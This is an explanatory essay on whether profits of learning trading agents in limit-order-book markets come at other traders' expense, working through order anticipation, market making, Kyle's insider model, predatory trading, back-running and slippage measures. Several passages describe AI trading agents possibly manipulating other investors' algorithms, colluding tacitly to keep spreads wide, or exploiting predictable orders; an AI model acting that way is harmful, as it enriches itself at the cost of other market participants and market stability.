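# Whether the profits of learning agents in shared markets come at other traders' expense

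## How agents profit in a market and how others could pay for it

A pension fund that wants to buy a large block of shares usually splits the order into equal slices and buys, say, one slice a minute. A trading program that has seen many such orders can learn that a run of evenly spaced purchases usually continues for a while. Suppose one program learns this and, by the end of the day, has made money it would not have made without the fund's buying. The question is who paid for that profit.

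When a trading firm detects a fund's large buy order and buys first, the fund is the most obvious loser. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) leaned toward this view when it requested public comment on high-speed trading in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). It wrote that the practice harms the large buyer, and asked whether it amounts to "a substantial transfer of wealth" from the people whose money institutions invest to the trading firms. It also quoted a 2003 textbook that calls such traders "parasitic", but cautioned that it had reached no final conclusions.

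A learned agent is a program whose trading policy comes from training or experience rather than fixed rules. Whether other traders lose about as much as the agent earns depends on how it earns the money, which depends on how an exchange sets prices from orders.

### The order book

Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, put the share of the world's financial markets that use a limit order book at more than half. The book is a list of offers to buy and to sell that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order names the worst price its owner will take, and it waits in the book until someone accepts it or the owner cancels it. A market order accepts the best waiting offers immediately. In most books the best price trades first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest, a rule that *Modeling metaorder impact with a Non-Markovian Zero Intelligence model* (2025) compares to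 a queue. Here is a small invented book:

| Price (dollars) | Shares for sale | Shares wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 100.09 | 500 | |
| 100.06 | 400 | |
| 100.04 | 300 | |
| 100.00 | | 300 |
| 99.98 | | 400 |
| 99.95 | | 500 |

The lowest selling price (the ask) is 100.04 and the highest buying price (the bid) is 100.00. The four-cent gap is the spread, and the halfway point, 100.02, is the mid price. Anyone who buys a share by market order and immediately sells it the same way loses four cents. A trader who had posted both of the orders on the other side earns those four cents. Market makers earn money this way, by keeping offers to buy and to sell open all the time.

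The market maker takes risks to earn the spread. It may end up holding many shares that nobody wants, and some of the traders who accept its offers know more than it does. If a buyer takes the 300 shares at 100.04 because good news is about to lift the price to 100.50, the market maker has to replace them at 46 cents a share more than it received, a loss of 138 dollars. To earn that back, it must buy and sell 3,450 shares at a four-cent spread. Losing to better-informed traders in this way is called adverse selection, and part of the spread compensates the market maker for it.

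### Large orders

Now suppose the fund buys 1,000 shares with a single market order. It gets 300 at 100.04, 400 at 100.06 and 300 at 100.09, an average of 100.063. The ask is now 100.09, and the mid price has risen from 100.02 to 100.045. This rise is the order's price impact. Here the cause is purely mechanical, because the fund used up the lower-priced offers. *Order flow and price formation* (Lillo, 2021) lists two other explanations for why prices tend to rise after purchases. Other traders may suspect that the buyer knows something and raise their own valuations, or the buyer may have correctly forecast a rise that was coming anyway. It matters which explanation dominates in real markets, because if the buyer was informed, the higher price is a correction that other people can use. A pension fund that buys because this month's contributions have arrived has no new information about what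 the shares are worth, and a program that pushes the price up ahead of the fund's order doesn't add any.

Traders slice large orders to reduce their impact on the price. Lillo calls a sequence of orders from one trading decision a metaorder, and notes that impact is the main trading cost for medium and large investors, because their early purchases make later ones more expensive. If new sellers arrived at 100.04 between slices, the fund could buy ten lots of 100 shares at that price and save 23 dollars compared with buying them all at once. Real order books don't recover this well between slices, so the fund still suffers some slippage, the gap between the price when the order began and the average price it paid.

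Equal slices at regular intervals are known as TWAP execution, for time-weighted average price. An order for *X* shares over *N* intervals becomes *N* purchases of *X*/*N*. It looks naive, but there is a case for it. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) gives the standard result that TWAP is optimal when impact is proportional to the size of the trade and the price otherwise wanders at random with constant volatility. The intuition is simple enough. If a slice of *x* shares raises its own price by *ηx*, for some constant *η*, then the impact costs *ηx*² in total for that slice. The sum of squares is smallest when the slices are equal. Two slices of 500 cost 500,000*η*, whereas 900 and 100 cost 820,000*η*. (This leaves out the part of the impact that lasts into later slices, which comes to roughly the same total however the order is cut, as long as the slices are many and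 small.)

So a fund can have sensible reasons to trade predictably. *RL-Exec* (2025) reports that execution desks still default to TWAP and VWAP, which follows the market's usual trading volume through the day, because these schedules are robust and can handle large orders. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) also calls TWAP a standard algorithm at banks and hedge funds. In *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) describe a narrower use of TWAP, in less developed markets and inside quantitative strategies, and acknowledge that more sophisticated methods exist. But they think faster traders can detect and exploit all the common schedules, including VWAP.

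### What the agent learns from

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. The program observes a state (for the market-making agent of Jafree and colleagues, the order book and its own stock of shares), takes an action such as posting or cancelling an order, and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, the program becomes more likely to take actions that led to more total reward. For an agent that trains on profit, the reward at each step is the change in its cash plus the market value of its shares. Designers often subtract fees or a penalty for holding too many shares. The reward includes no term for anyone else's payoff, so if one action earns three dollars by making the fund's purchases more expensive and another earns three dollars by making them cheaper, training does not favor either one.

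In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that an AI system targets whatever measure its reward function specifies, which in markets is the individual trader's return, while the common good is a stable and efficient market. Hall presented this as a risk from future trading systems, not as something already visible in markets. The gap between private return and common good is much older than neural networks, but a learning agent can end up using a strategy that nobody thought of, and its designers may not know afterwards which strategy it found.

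### Where the profit can come from

The simplest way for an agent to profit is to earn the spread, the difference between the prices at which it offers to buy and sell. It posts both orders and earns that difference when impatient sellers and buyers accept them. The SEC notes that many exchanges also pay a small rebate to traders whose waiting orders get filled. The agent doesn't need to predict the price to profit this way, although it does better if it can tell when to hold back its orders.

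Traders can also profit from better information. Hall uses the term value trader for someone who looks for facts about a company or an economy that the price does not yet reflect. Such a trader buys what is underpriced, which pushes the price toward what the asset is worth. A market maker that sold to the value trader may have suffered adverse selection, but not every informed trade causes the other side a loss. The SEC gives the example of a firm that buys a fund and sells the basket of shares inside it because their prices have drifted apart. Its counterparty may be a market maker that earns the spread, and both can profit.

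A firm can also profit by trading ahead of a predictable order, which the SEC calls order anticipation. The firm detects a large buyer, buys first, waits for the large buyer's demand to raise the price, and then sells, possibly to that same buyer. If the price falls instead, the firm can still sell its shares to the large buyer, which gives it free protection against a larger loss. This is legal when the firm works from public data, for example with pattern-recognition software. It becomes front-running, which is illegal, when the firm misuses a client's order or breaches a duty to the client. Hall calls a trader who works from other people's supply and demand a flow-analysis trader. He notes that if an asset is already underpriced but more selling is coming, the flow-analysis trader sells too and drives the price further from the asset's value.

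The profit from anticipating trades is limited. Lillo describes models in which only the surprising part of a trade moves the price. Let *ε* be +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, and let *ε̂* be the best prediction of *ε* from earlier trades. The price then moves by *G*(*ε* − *ε̂*) plus noise, where *G* is a constant. When past trades make a purchase 90 per cent likely, *ε̂* is 0.8. A purchase then moves the price by only 0.2*G* and a sale moves it by −1.8*G*, so the expected movement is zero. In such a market, an agent can't expect to profit from anticipating the fund's next slice unless it spots the pattern earlier or reads it better than the other traders do.

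An agent may also profit by misleading other traders. In what the SEC calls momentum ignition, a firm takes a position, then rapidly sends and cancels orders and makes a few real trades so that other traders' algorithms react and move the price in its favor. Algorithms that buy because the price has just risen are natural targets. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein that shows how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who trade this way.

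Agents can profit from coordinating even when nobody deceives anyone. Suppose two market makers both quote 100.00 and 100.04. Either could win all the buyers by offering shares at 100.03, but the other would respond, and both would soon earn less. If each learns not to undercut the other, they share a four-cent spread without communicating. This is tacit cooperation between rivals, and regulators are worried about it. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of offers to trade with.

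### Exploitation, externality and three questions

For trading agents, a useful definition of exploitation is earning profit from a regularity in another party's behaviour, whether or not that party ends up worse off. A chess player exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence in the same sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Exploitation* (2001) observes that nobody condemns the player for it. In ordinary speech, exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, but the entry separates harmful exploitation from the mutually beneficial kind, which leaves both parties better off.

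An agent's externality is the change that its presence or policy causes in other parties' payoffs, including any harm to them. These parties include people who never trade with the agent. Economists sometimes reserve the term for effects that do not pass through prices, but the wider sense fits markets better because most of traders' effects on one another do pass through prices.

The invented order book shows how much exploitation and harm can differ. The fund still has to buy three slices of 100 shares. Later in the day, another investor will sell 300 shares by market order. One market maker owns the orders at 100.04 and 100.00, and nobody else intervenes. Without the program, the fund pays 100.04 a share, the investor receives 100.00, and the market maker earns 12 dollars in total.

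Suppose first that the program trades ahead. It buys the 300 shares at 100.04 and offers them at 100.05, which is now the lowest ask, and the fund's slices take them. Alternatively, the program uses its forecast to compete for the fund's business. It offers 300 shares at 100.03, because it expects three slices, and bids 100.01 to buy the shares back. The fund and the investor both get a better price than before, and the market maker's orders sit untouched. Compared with the day without the program, the accounts change as follows:

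| Change in dollars | Program trades ahead | Program offers better prices |
|---|---|---|
| Program | +3 | +6 |
| Fund | −3 | +3 |
| Selling investor | 0 | +3 |
| Market maker | 0 | −12 |

In both cases, the program exploits the regularity of the fund's trading. When it trades ahead of the fund, its whole profit comes from the fund. When it offers better prices, the fund gains too, and all the gains come from the market maker. Each column adds up to zero because the same 300 shares pass from the investor to the fund either way, and only the division of the money differs.

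The total can also fall if a worthwhile trade does not happen. In the earlier example, where two market makers hold the ask at 100.04, a buyer who values a share at 100.03 stays away, even if one of the market makers would have accepted as little as 100.02. Nobody gets the one-cent surplus that trade would have created, which is the difference between what the share was worth to the buyer and the least the seller would have accepted.

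"Who paid?" therefore needs to be split into three questions: whether the exploited trader loses, whether somebody else loses, and whether all the parties together lose. Answering one does little to answer the others.

Most tests of AI trading agents do not measure whether the agents' profits come at other traders' expense. The University of Hong Kong's HKU Business School had language models trade in live currency markets to find out whether they could do so profitably, and named Alibaba's Qwen as the model with the strongest profit. *TRADERBENCH*, a benchmark of 12 models, has a cryptocurrency track with four progressive kinds of market manipulation, but it tests how well an agent copes with manipulation, not whether the agent manipulates anyone. An agent's profit does not show whether it harmed others. In the table above, the program earns twice as much when it helps the fund as when it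 hurts it, and choosing different prices would reverse the order. Some tests could not detect harm to others at all. *RL-Exec* criticises the many studies that replay recorded prices and ignore the agent's own effect on the market. In such a replay, the agent's orders cannot change the price that anyone else gets.

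## When one trader's gain must be another's loss

Trading is zero-sum if each trader's profit is measured against what it would have had by keeping its original cash and shares. Suppose a share is worth *v* at the end of the day. Someone who bought *q* shares at price *p* has made *q*(*v* − *p*), and a sale counts as a purchase of a negative quantity. A trader's trading profit is the sum of these amounts over all its trades. Each trade adds *q*(*v* − *p*) to the buyer's trading profit and subtracts the same amount from the seller's, so before fees, the trading profits of everyone in the market sum to zero, whatever *v* turns out to be.

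So if a learned agent makes 6 dollars, everyone else's trading profits sum to −6. It is tempting to conclude that the agent took 6 dollars from them, or from whichever trader it was exploiting. The invented order book shows why this doesn't follow. A fund bought 300 shares there, an investor sold 300, and a program either traded ahead of the fund or offered both of them better prices than the market maker did. Suppose the shares are worth 101 dollars at the close. The trading profits, in dollars, are then:

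| | No program | Program trades ahead | Program offers better prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | +288 | +285 | +291 |
| Selling investor | −300 | −300 | −297 |
| Market maker | +12 | +12 | 0 |
| Program | | +3 | +6 |

Each column sums to zero, but finding the program's effect on a trader requires comparing two columns. Most of the money in the table comes from the rise in the share price, which has nothing to do with the program. In the middle column, the fund makes a profit of 285 dollars even though the program harms it. In the last column, only the investor loses money, but the program was exploiting the fund's pattern, not the investor's, and the investor would have lost 3 dollars more without the program.

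A loss in these accounts also doesn't mean the trader regrets the trade. The investor may have needed 30,000 dollars that afternoon for a house deposit, and might happily sell again even knowing that the price was about to rise by a dollar.

### Private values

Wah, Wright and Wellman (2017), in *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions*, count the benefit of raising cash for something like a house deposit as part of a trader's gain. In their model, an asset has a common value, which is the same for everybody, and each ordinary trader also has a private value for holding one more unit, which shrinks as the trader's holding grows. A fund with contributions to invest has a high private value, and someone who needs cash has a low or negative one. The buyer's surplus is the common value plus the buyer's private value, minus the price. The seller's surplus is the price minus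 both the common value and the seller's private value.

Suppose the common value is 100, the buyer's private value is 3 and the seller's is −2. If they trade at 101, the buyer gains 2 and the seller gains 3. If they trade at 99, the buyer gains 4 and the seller gains 1. If they trade at 101 and the common value turns out to be 90, the buyer loses 8 and the seller gains 13. The total gain is 5 in each case. The price and the common value cancel in the sum, leaving the difference between the two private values, so total surplus depends only on who ends up with the asset. The cash identity is the special case in which nobody has a private value.

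An agent that trades purely for profit has no private value either. Let *G* be what the agent gains by being in the market, and *T* the change it causes in welfare, which is the sum of everyone's surplus, including the agent's. The combined surplus of everyone else then changes by *T* − *G*. If *T* is zero, the others together lose exactly what the agent gains. If *T* is larger than *G*, they gain overall, and if *T* is negative, they lose more than the agent gains. In the invented order book, *T* was zero whichever way the program traded.

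### Four traders and a market maker

*T* can be positive even when the agent only buys low and sells high. This numerical example is adapted from one that Wah and colleagues give in symbols. Two buyers value a unit at 10 and 6, and two sellers value theirs at 8 and 4. Each posts an order at their own value, and they arrive in the sequence buyer 10, seller 8, seller 4, buyer 6. When an arriving order matches a waiting one, they trade at the waiting order's price.

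Without a market maker, buyer 10 finds nobody to trade with and leaves an order to buy at 10. Seller 8 arrives and takes it, for a surplus of 2. Seller 4 then leaves an order to sell at 4, and buyer 6 takes it, also for a surplus of 2. The total surplus is 4, but the best possible total is 6, which requires buyer 10 to end up with seller 4's unit and the other two not to trade. The traders miss this because buyer 10 and seller 4 arrive at different times.

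Now a market maker joins, bidding 6.50 and offering to sell at 7.50. Buyer 10 buys from it at 7.50. Seller 8 finds no acceptable price. Seller 4 sells to the maker at 6.50, and buyer 6 finds no acceptable price. The maker has sold one unit and bought one back, for a profit of 1. The next table shows everyone's surplus under these quotes and several wider pairs.

| Maker's quotes | Buyer 10 | Seller 8 | Seller 4 | Buyer 6 | Four traders together | Maker | Everyone |
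|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | | 4 |
| 6.50 and 7.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 and 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 and 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4.01 and 9.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 5.98 | 6 |

In every row with a maker, *T* is 2 because the right two people trade. The spread affects only who gets the money. With a spread of 1, the four traders are better off as a group; at 2 they break even, and beyond that they lose. Their loss is always smaller than the maker's profit, since part of that profit is surplus that would not otherwise have existed. But an agent trained on profit alone that somehow learned these four values would end up near the bottom row.

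Seller 8 and buyer 6 each lose the 2 they would otherwise have had, although neither trades with the maker. Both of the maker's counterparties gain. With quotes of 5 and 8, the four traders as a group are worse off, but someone who checked only the maker's counterparties would find no losses.

The result also depends on the order in which the traders happen to arrive. In 8 of the 24 possible orders, they reach the best outcome without the maker's help, so its profit comes entirely at the others' expense. Averaged over all 24 orders, a maker that always quotes between 6 and 8 adds two thirds of 2, or about 1.33, so the four traders gain on average only if the spread is below 1.33.

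The benefit exists only because traders leave. After the two bad trades, seller 8 has no unit but values one at 8, while buyer 6 owns a unit it values at 6. If both came back, they could trade at 7 and recover the missing 2 by themselves. Wah and colleagues conclude more generally that liquidity is valuable only if waiting or returning to the market has a cost. In their full simulations, a market maker usually raised total welfare but did not always leave the other traders better off.

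### When the profit comes from information

The four traders all had the same information about the asset. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the standard model of a market in which one trader knows something the others don't. In its simplest version, that trader's gain exactly equals the others' combined loss.

Traders exchange an asset in a single auction. Its value *v* is normally distributed around a known price *p*₀ with standard deviation *σ*v. An insider knows *v* and orders *x* shares. Noise traders, who do not know *v* and trade for unexplained reasons, order a random net amount *u* with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*u. Competing market makers see only the sum *x* + *u*, so they cannot tell informed orders from uninformed ones. They set the price equal to the best estimate of *v* given that sum, so they break even on average.

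Suppose the price follows the rule *p* = *p*₀ + *λ*(*x* + *u*), where *λ* is the price impact of one share. The insider then expects to make (*v* − *p*₀ − *λx*)*x*, which is largest at *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/2*λ*. The market makers know that the insider behaves like this, and the best estimate of *v* from the total order gives them

*λ* = (*σ*v²/2*λ*) / (*σ*v²/4*λ*² + *σ*u²).

Solving for *λ* gives *λ* = *σ*v/2*σ*u. With the best order, the insider makes a profit of (*v* − *p*₀)²/4*λ*, which averages *σ*v²/4*λ* = *σ*u*σ*v/2 over all values of *v*. The noise traders lose *u*(*p* − *v*). Since *u* is unrelated to *v* and to *x*, only the *λu*² term has a nonzero average, so their expected loss is *λσ*u² = *σ*u*σ*v/2, the same as the insider's average profit.

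For example, let *σ*u be 1,000 shares and *σ*v 2 dollars, with a starting price of 50. An order of 1,000 shares then moves the price by one dollar, and the insider expects to make 1,000 dollars, all of it from the noise traders. The money usually passes through the market makers. If the asset is worth 52, the insider buys 1,000 shares. If the noise traders' orders cancel out, the price is 51 and the insider's 1,000 dollars come from the market makers. On another day there is no news, only the noise traders trade, buying 1,000 shares at 51, and the market makers earn the 1,000 dollars back. This is adverse selection again, with the market makers' loss passed on to people who had no part in the original trade.

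If the insider disappeared, orders would contain no information, the price would stay at 50, and the noise traders would lose nothing on average. So the insider causes their loss. *T* is zero because noise traders order the same amounts however much it costs them. If they doubled the amounts they trade, the insider would earn twice as much without moving the price any more.

### When the profit is a fee for taking on risk

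*Liquidity and Market Structure* (Grossman and Miller, 1988) models a market in which one side also pays the other, and does so gladly. A seller arrives before the natural buyers, and news may move the price before they come. The seller can wait and carry that risk, or sell to market makers, who carry it until the buyers arrive. Grossman and Miller call this service immediacy.

The seller and the market makers are equally averse to risk. Carrying *i* shares costs any of them *as*²*i*²/2, where *a* measures aversion to risk and *s*² is the variance of the price over the wait. With *M* market makers, the seller immediately sells a fraction *M*/(1 + *M*) of its *i* shares, at *as*²*i*/(1 + *M*) below the price expected later.

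Suppose a seller has 400 shares, and the risk of holding them all while waiting is as bad for the seller as losing 16 dollars. The seller sells 100 shares to each of three market makers at a discount of two cents a share and keeps the other 100. The discount costs the seller 6 dollars on average. But the risk of holding a quarter of the position is only a sixteenth as bad, or equivalent to losing 1 dollar. This reduction is worth 15 dollars to the seller, who ends up 9 dollars better off after the discount. Each market maker earns 2 dollars on average for taking on a risk that is as bad for it as losing 1 dollar.

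The market makers have won 6 dollars in cash and the seller has lost 6. But both have gained in surplus, the market makers by 3 and the seller by 9, so *T* is 12. This is because four people carrying a quarter each bear 4 dollars' worth of risk in total instead of 16. The later buyers pay what they would have paid anyway.

Market makers also pay to be available, and new ones join until the return just covers that cost. If being available for this sale costs each of them a dollar, three will join and none will gain anything, while the seller still gains the 9 dollars. A lone market maker would do better, taking half the shares at a discount of four cents and collecting 8 dollars for 4 dollars' worth of risk. The seller would still gain, but only 4 dollars.

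Many of the profits a learned agent makes from a large seller could be of this sort. The agent predicts that the price will recover after the sale, buys during the sale, and makes money because the seller was in a hurry.

### When the agent sells alongside the seller

Traders can also use the same forecast to profit at the seller's expense. In *Predatory Trading*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) describe large traders who know that someone else has to sell and who have little spare money to buy with. These traders sell too, then buy back after the price has fallen.

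In their numerical example there are 40 shares, each with an expected final value of 140. Two large traders hold 8 shares each and can hold at most 10 each. Long-term investors hold the other 24, and the price they will pay falls by one dollar for each additional share they hold. The price is therefore 140 − 24 = 116. One of the large traders then gets into financial distress and has to sell all its shares.

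If the distressed trader sold alone, the price would fall from 116 to 108 and its 8 shares would bring in 896 dollars. The other large trader, the predator, could then buy the 2 shares it still has room for at an average of 109, for 218 dollars. Instead, the predator sells its own 8 shares at the same time and speed as the distressed trader. The price falls from 116 to 100, and the distressed trader gets only 864 dollars, 32 less than if it had sold alone. The predator also gets 864 dollars for its shares, then buys 10 at an average of 105, for 1,050 dollars. It ends up with the same 10 shares for a net 186 dollars instead of 218, a gain of 32.

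In the basic model, the predator gains exactly what the victim loses. The long-term investors are unaffected as a group, since they buy the extra shares as the price falls and sell them back at the same prices as it recovers. The 40 shares end up with the same owners with or without the predation.

The victim loses more than the predator gains when the predator causes the distress. Suppose the second trader was solvent at 116, but its lenders will make it liquidate if its wealth falls too far, and the predator's selling makes that happen. Without that selling, both large traders would have bought 2 more shares at an average of 118. If we apply the example's prices to this case, the victim ends up 300 dollars worse off than it would have been, and the predator only 50 dollars better off. The remaining 250 dollars of expected profit go to the long-term investors, who now hold 30 shares instead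 of 20.

Whether the 250 dollars are a gain to these investors depends on why they wanted a discount. Brunnermeier and Pedersen mention risk aversion and institutional obstacles among the possible reasons. If the discount equals the investors' cost of holding the additional shares, they gain nothing. *T* is then −250, because ten shares have moved from a trader who could hold them easily to investors who could not. If the investors wanted a discount because they underestimated the asset's value, the 250 dollars are a windfall.

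Predation also needs a shortage of buyers. Suppose three large traders each have room for ten shares, and one of them is in distress. If each holds more than five at the start, the two healthy traders sell first and buy later. If each holds fewer than five, the healthy traders start buying immediately because each wants to fill up before the other does, and the price rises while the distressed trader is selling. The seller then gains by announcing the sale in advance, which is called sunshine trading. Whether a predictable order is dangerous or cheap to execute therefore depends on how much money is waiting on the other side, which can't be determined from the order itself.

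### When the large trader is the one with the information

The seller in the last two models had no special knowledge. In *Back-Running*, Yang and Zhu (2020) study large orders from investors who have done research. A back-runner, which knows nothing about the asset itself, detects what the investor bought in the first round of trading, infers that the news is probably good, and buys alongside the investor in the second round. Otherwise the model is Kyle's, with two auctions instead of one.

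The investor responds by adding random trades to the first order to make their information harder to infer. This costs money, but without it a back-runner who saw the order perfectly would learn everything the investor knows.

The expected profits below, in dollars, come from Yang and Zhu's formulas. The calculation uses one investor, back-runners who see the first order exactly, and the same numbers as the Kyle example (1,000 shares of noise trading in each round and 2 dollars of uncertainty about the value). The last column is off by a dollar because of rounding.

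| | No back-runner | One back-runner | Ten back-runners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | +1,755 | +1,294 | +1,362 |
| Back-runners together | | +370 | +113 |
| Noise traders | −1,755 | −1,664 | −1,474 |

One back-runner earns 370 dollars and costs the investor 461. The other 91 dollars go to the noise traders, who are uninformed. To protect itself, the investor trades less on its information in the first round. Orders in that round then reveal less information, so the market makers move the price by 83 cents per 1,000 shares instead of 92, and the noise traders get better prices.

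The mismatch between the investor's loss and the back-runners' profit is much bigger with ten back-runners. The investor is 393 dollars worse off than with none, but the back-runners together make only 113 dollars. The noise traders are 281 dollars better off. The ten back-runners compete with one another for the same information. The investor also trades more randomly, with a standard deviation of 614 shares in its random trades, compared with 160 when there is one back-runner. Since only the investor knows which part of its order was random, it can profit in the second round from back-runners who mistook the random part for information. This is why it does slightly better against ten back-runners than against one.

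When back-runners can already detect the investor's order almost exactly, detecting it more precisely lowers their own profits if there are four or more of them, and raises the investor's if there are six or more. So an agent that learns to read order flow more accurately doesn't necessarily take more from the trader it is reading, at least once several rivals have learned to do the same.

Yang and Zhu caution that the model is stylized, with two rounds and noise traders whose orders are fixed in advance. It starts with an investor who already has the information, which almost guarantees that *T* is zero. If smaller profits led investors to do less research, prices would become less accurate, and the table would not reflect that.

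An agent's profit is not enough to tell these strategies apart in practice. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (Van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) tests three of these models on Swedish trading records and sets out what each implies when an institution is buying. A market maker sells to the institution, and the price falls back afterwards. A predator buys early and sells before the institution has finished, and the price also falls back. A back-runner buys late, after it has had time to learn, and the price stays up. Either a helpful agent or a harmful one could therefore be present when the price falls back, and only the direction of the agent's trades distinguishes them.

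They also raise a possibility that none of the three models contains. Competing high-speed firms might knowingly lose money at first by selling to every institution, to discover which orders are large. The firms would then recover their losses by trading along with the large orders. Large, slow orders would thus subsidize small ones, and investors as a group might lose nothing.

### Effects that move money and effects that change the total

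Economists call an agent's effect on other people a pecuniary externality if it changes only the prices at which they trade. The fund suffers one when it pays a cent more because a program bought first. The fund is worse off, but the program gains the same cent, so total surplus is unchanged. Real externalities change the total. The market maker in the four-trader example produces a real benefit of 2 by changing who ends up with the goods, and the predator that pushes a solvent trader into liquidation may destroy 250 dollars of surplus.

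A regulator can raise total welfare by stopping a harmful real effect. Stopping a pure transfer gives the victim exactly as much as it takes from the agent, so the case for doing it has to rest on who deserves the money.

But trades rarely just transfer money from one trader to another, because people respond to prices. In the Kyle example, an uninformed purchase of 1,000 shares pushes the price up by a dollar. Suppose a pension fund would get an extra 60 cents of value per share from holding the shares now. Without the insider, it would buy at 50 dollars and gain 600 dollars. With the insider in the market, it stays away, and nobody receives the 600 dollars. Kyle's model has no such loss because its noise traders can't choose to stay away.

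Spending on the contest is also a real cost. If the single back-runner pays 200 dollars for the computers and data it needs to earn its 370, it keeps 170, the others still lose 370 between them, and the combined total falls by 200. Trading can also have a benefit outside the market. In Kyle's single auction, half of the insider's information reaches the price, and a more accurate price might help somebody such as a company deciding whether to build a factory. The model includes no such person, so its total leaves out any such benefit.

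### When the two are tied together

The other parties together lose exactly what the agent gains only if the agent doesn't change the total value that everyone gets from the market. The total stays the same if the same people end up with the same assets, nobody carries more or less risk along the way, no worthwhile trade is added or lost, and nobody spends anything to win or protect the money. An agent that comes between a buyer and a seller who would have traded anyway, and who need the trade at any price, nearly meets all these conditions.

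The exploited trader alone bears the loss only if everyone else's gains and losses also cancel out. This happens when there is a single predator and the trader was going to sell anyway. It doesn't happen with a back-runner, where *T* is just as certainly zero but the investor loses more than the back-runner makes, because the investor's defensive trading improves prices for other traders. It also doesn't happen with the program that undercuts the market maker, because the fund whose pattern the program exploits comes out ahead.

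The agent's gain no longer equals the other traders' combined loss once the agent changes who holds what or who carries the risk. The others lose less than the agent gains, or even gain themselves, if it connects traders who would not otherwise have found each other or takes risk from someone who finds it more expensive to carry. They lose more than the agent gains if it forces solvent traders to sell or keeps willing traders out of the market.

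Whether an agent's profit matches its target's loss can depend on how the target reacts. A fund that must own 1,000 shares by the close, at any price, pays about as much extra as an agent makes by buying ahead and reselling to it. If the fund instead gives up on the last 200 shares because they have become too expensive, it also loses the difference between what those shares were worth to it and what they would have cost without the agent. The agent does not gain that amount.

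## What slippage and welfare figures measure, and against which baseline

A fund that bought shares while a trading program was active knows what it paid, but not what it would have paid without the program. The usual substitute is the arrival price, which is the mid price when the order began and which anyone can look up. Slippage is measured from this price.

Let *P*₀ be the arrival price, *P* the average price of the trades, and *d* either +1 for a purchase or −1 for a sale. Then

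slippage in basis points = 10,000 × *d* × (*P* − *P*₀) / *P*₀.

Positive slippage is a cost whether the trader is buying or selling. If a fund buys 300 units at an average of 100.0705 and the arrival price is 100, its slippage is 7.05 basis points, or 300 × 0.0705 = 21.15 in money. A fund that sold 300 units at the same average would have a slippage of −7.05 basis points, because it received 21.15 more than the arrival price implied. Jafree and colleagues use this measure, and their simulated fund had a slippage of 7.05 basis points when it bought 300 units with no learned agent in the market.

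Some slippage is normal even for a trader too small to move the price, because anyone who buys immediately pays half the spread above the mid price. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) puts this cost at 0.519 ticks for a heavily traded index future, or about $6.49 a contract.

### Where the measurement starts and stops

Slippage is one version of implementation shortfall, a broader measure which compares real trading with an imaginary portfolio that trades at the prices its manager had in mind. In an example from Hasbrouck (2018), *Trading/transaction cost analysis (TCA)*, a strategy buys at 22 and sells at 24 on paper, but in practice buys at 22.10 and sells at 23.80, so the shortfall is 30 cents.

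The result depends heavily on the reference price. In another of Hasbrouck's examples, a manager tells a trader before the market opens to buy Microsoft shares, and a few days later to sell them. The trader buys at $65.49 and sells at $65.80, a profit of 31 cents a share. With the previous days' closing prices as the reference, the manager's choice of share lost 5 cents and the trader's execution gained 36 cents. With the opening prices on the two days as the reference, the choice of share lost 70 cents and the execution gained $1.01.

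Slippage measured from the arrival price can omit part of the harm a learned agent does. Suppose the agent recognizes the fund's habits and buys before the fund's first slice, raising the mid price from 100 to 100.05. If the fund still pays 100.0705 on average, its slippage from the arrival price is only about 2 basis points, because the arrival price already includes the other 5. Measuring from the price when the fund decided to buy would include those 5. *Effective Trade Execution* (2012) lists this kind of price change separately, as a delay cost.

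The same work also charges for shares that the trader wanted but never got. Let *X* be the number of shares ordered, *x* the number bought, *P*d the price at the decision and *P*N the price at the end. For a purchase, leaving out fees,

shortfall = *x*(*P* − *P*d) + (*X* − *x*)(*P*N − *P*d).

Suppose the fund buys 200 of its 300 units at an average of 100.05 and then gives up, and the price ends the day at 100.60. The completed trades cost 10 dollars more than they would have at the decision price of 100, which is 5 basis points. The 100 units it didn't buy add 60 dollars, bringing the shortfall on the whole order to about 23 basis points. On completed trades alone, the fund that gave up did better than the one that bought everything at a cost of 7.05 basis points. An agent that drives a fund out of the market can therefore appear to have lowered the fund's costs.

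Even the full shortfall values the missing units at the final market price. If that price had fallen back to 100, those units would have added nothing to the shortfall, however badly the fund needed them.

### Effective and realised spreads

Public reports on US share trading use two measures of individual trades, the effective spread and the realised spread, both defined in the federal rules (eCFR, *NMS security designation and definitions*). For a purchase, each is twice the difference between the trade price and a mid price. For a sale, the sign is reversed. The effective spread uses the mid price when the order arrived, and the realised spread uses the mid price some time after the trade. Hasbrouck works with half of each, which is the cost to one side.

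In Hasbrouck's example, a buyer pays 10.40 when the mid price is 10.35, and five minutes later the mid price is 10.37. The effective cost is 5 cents and the realised cost is 3. The other 2 cents are price impact. Some people read the realised cost as the seller's profit, since the seller received 10.40 for something now worth 10.37. The realised cost can be negative. For one broker's small market orders in Agilent shares in November 2013, Hasbrouck calculates an average effective cost of 0.77 cents and a realised cost of −2.57 cents. By this measure, the counterparties lost money even though the customers had paid more than the mid price.

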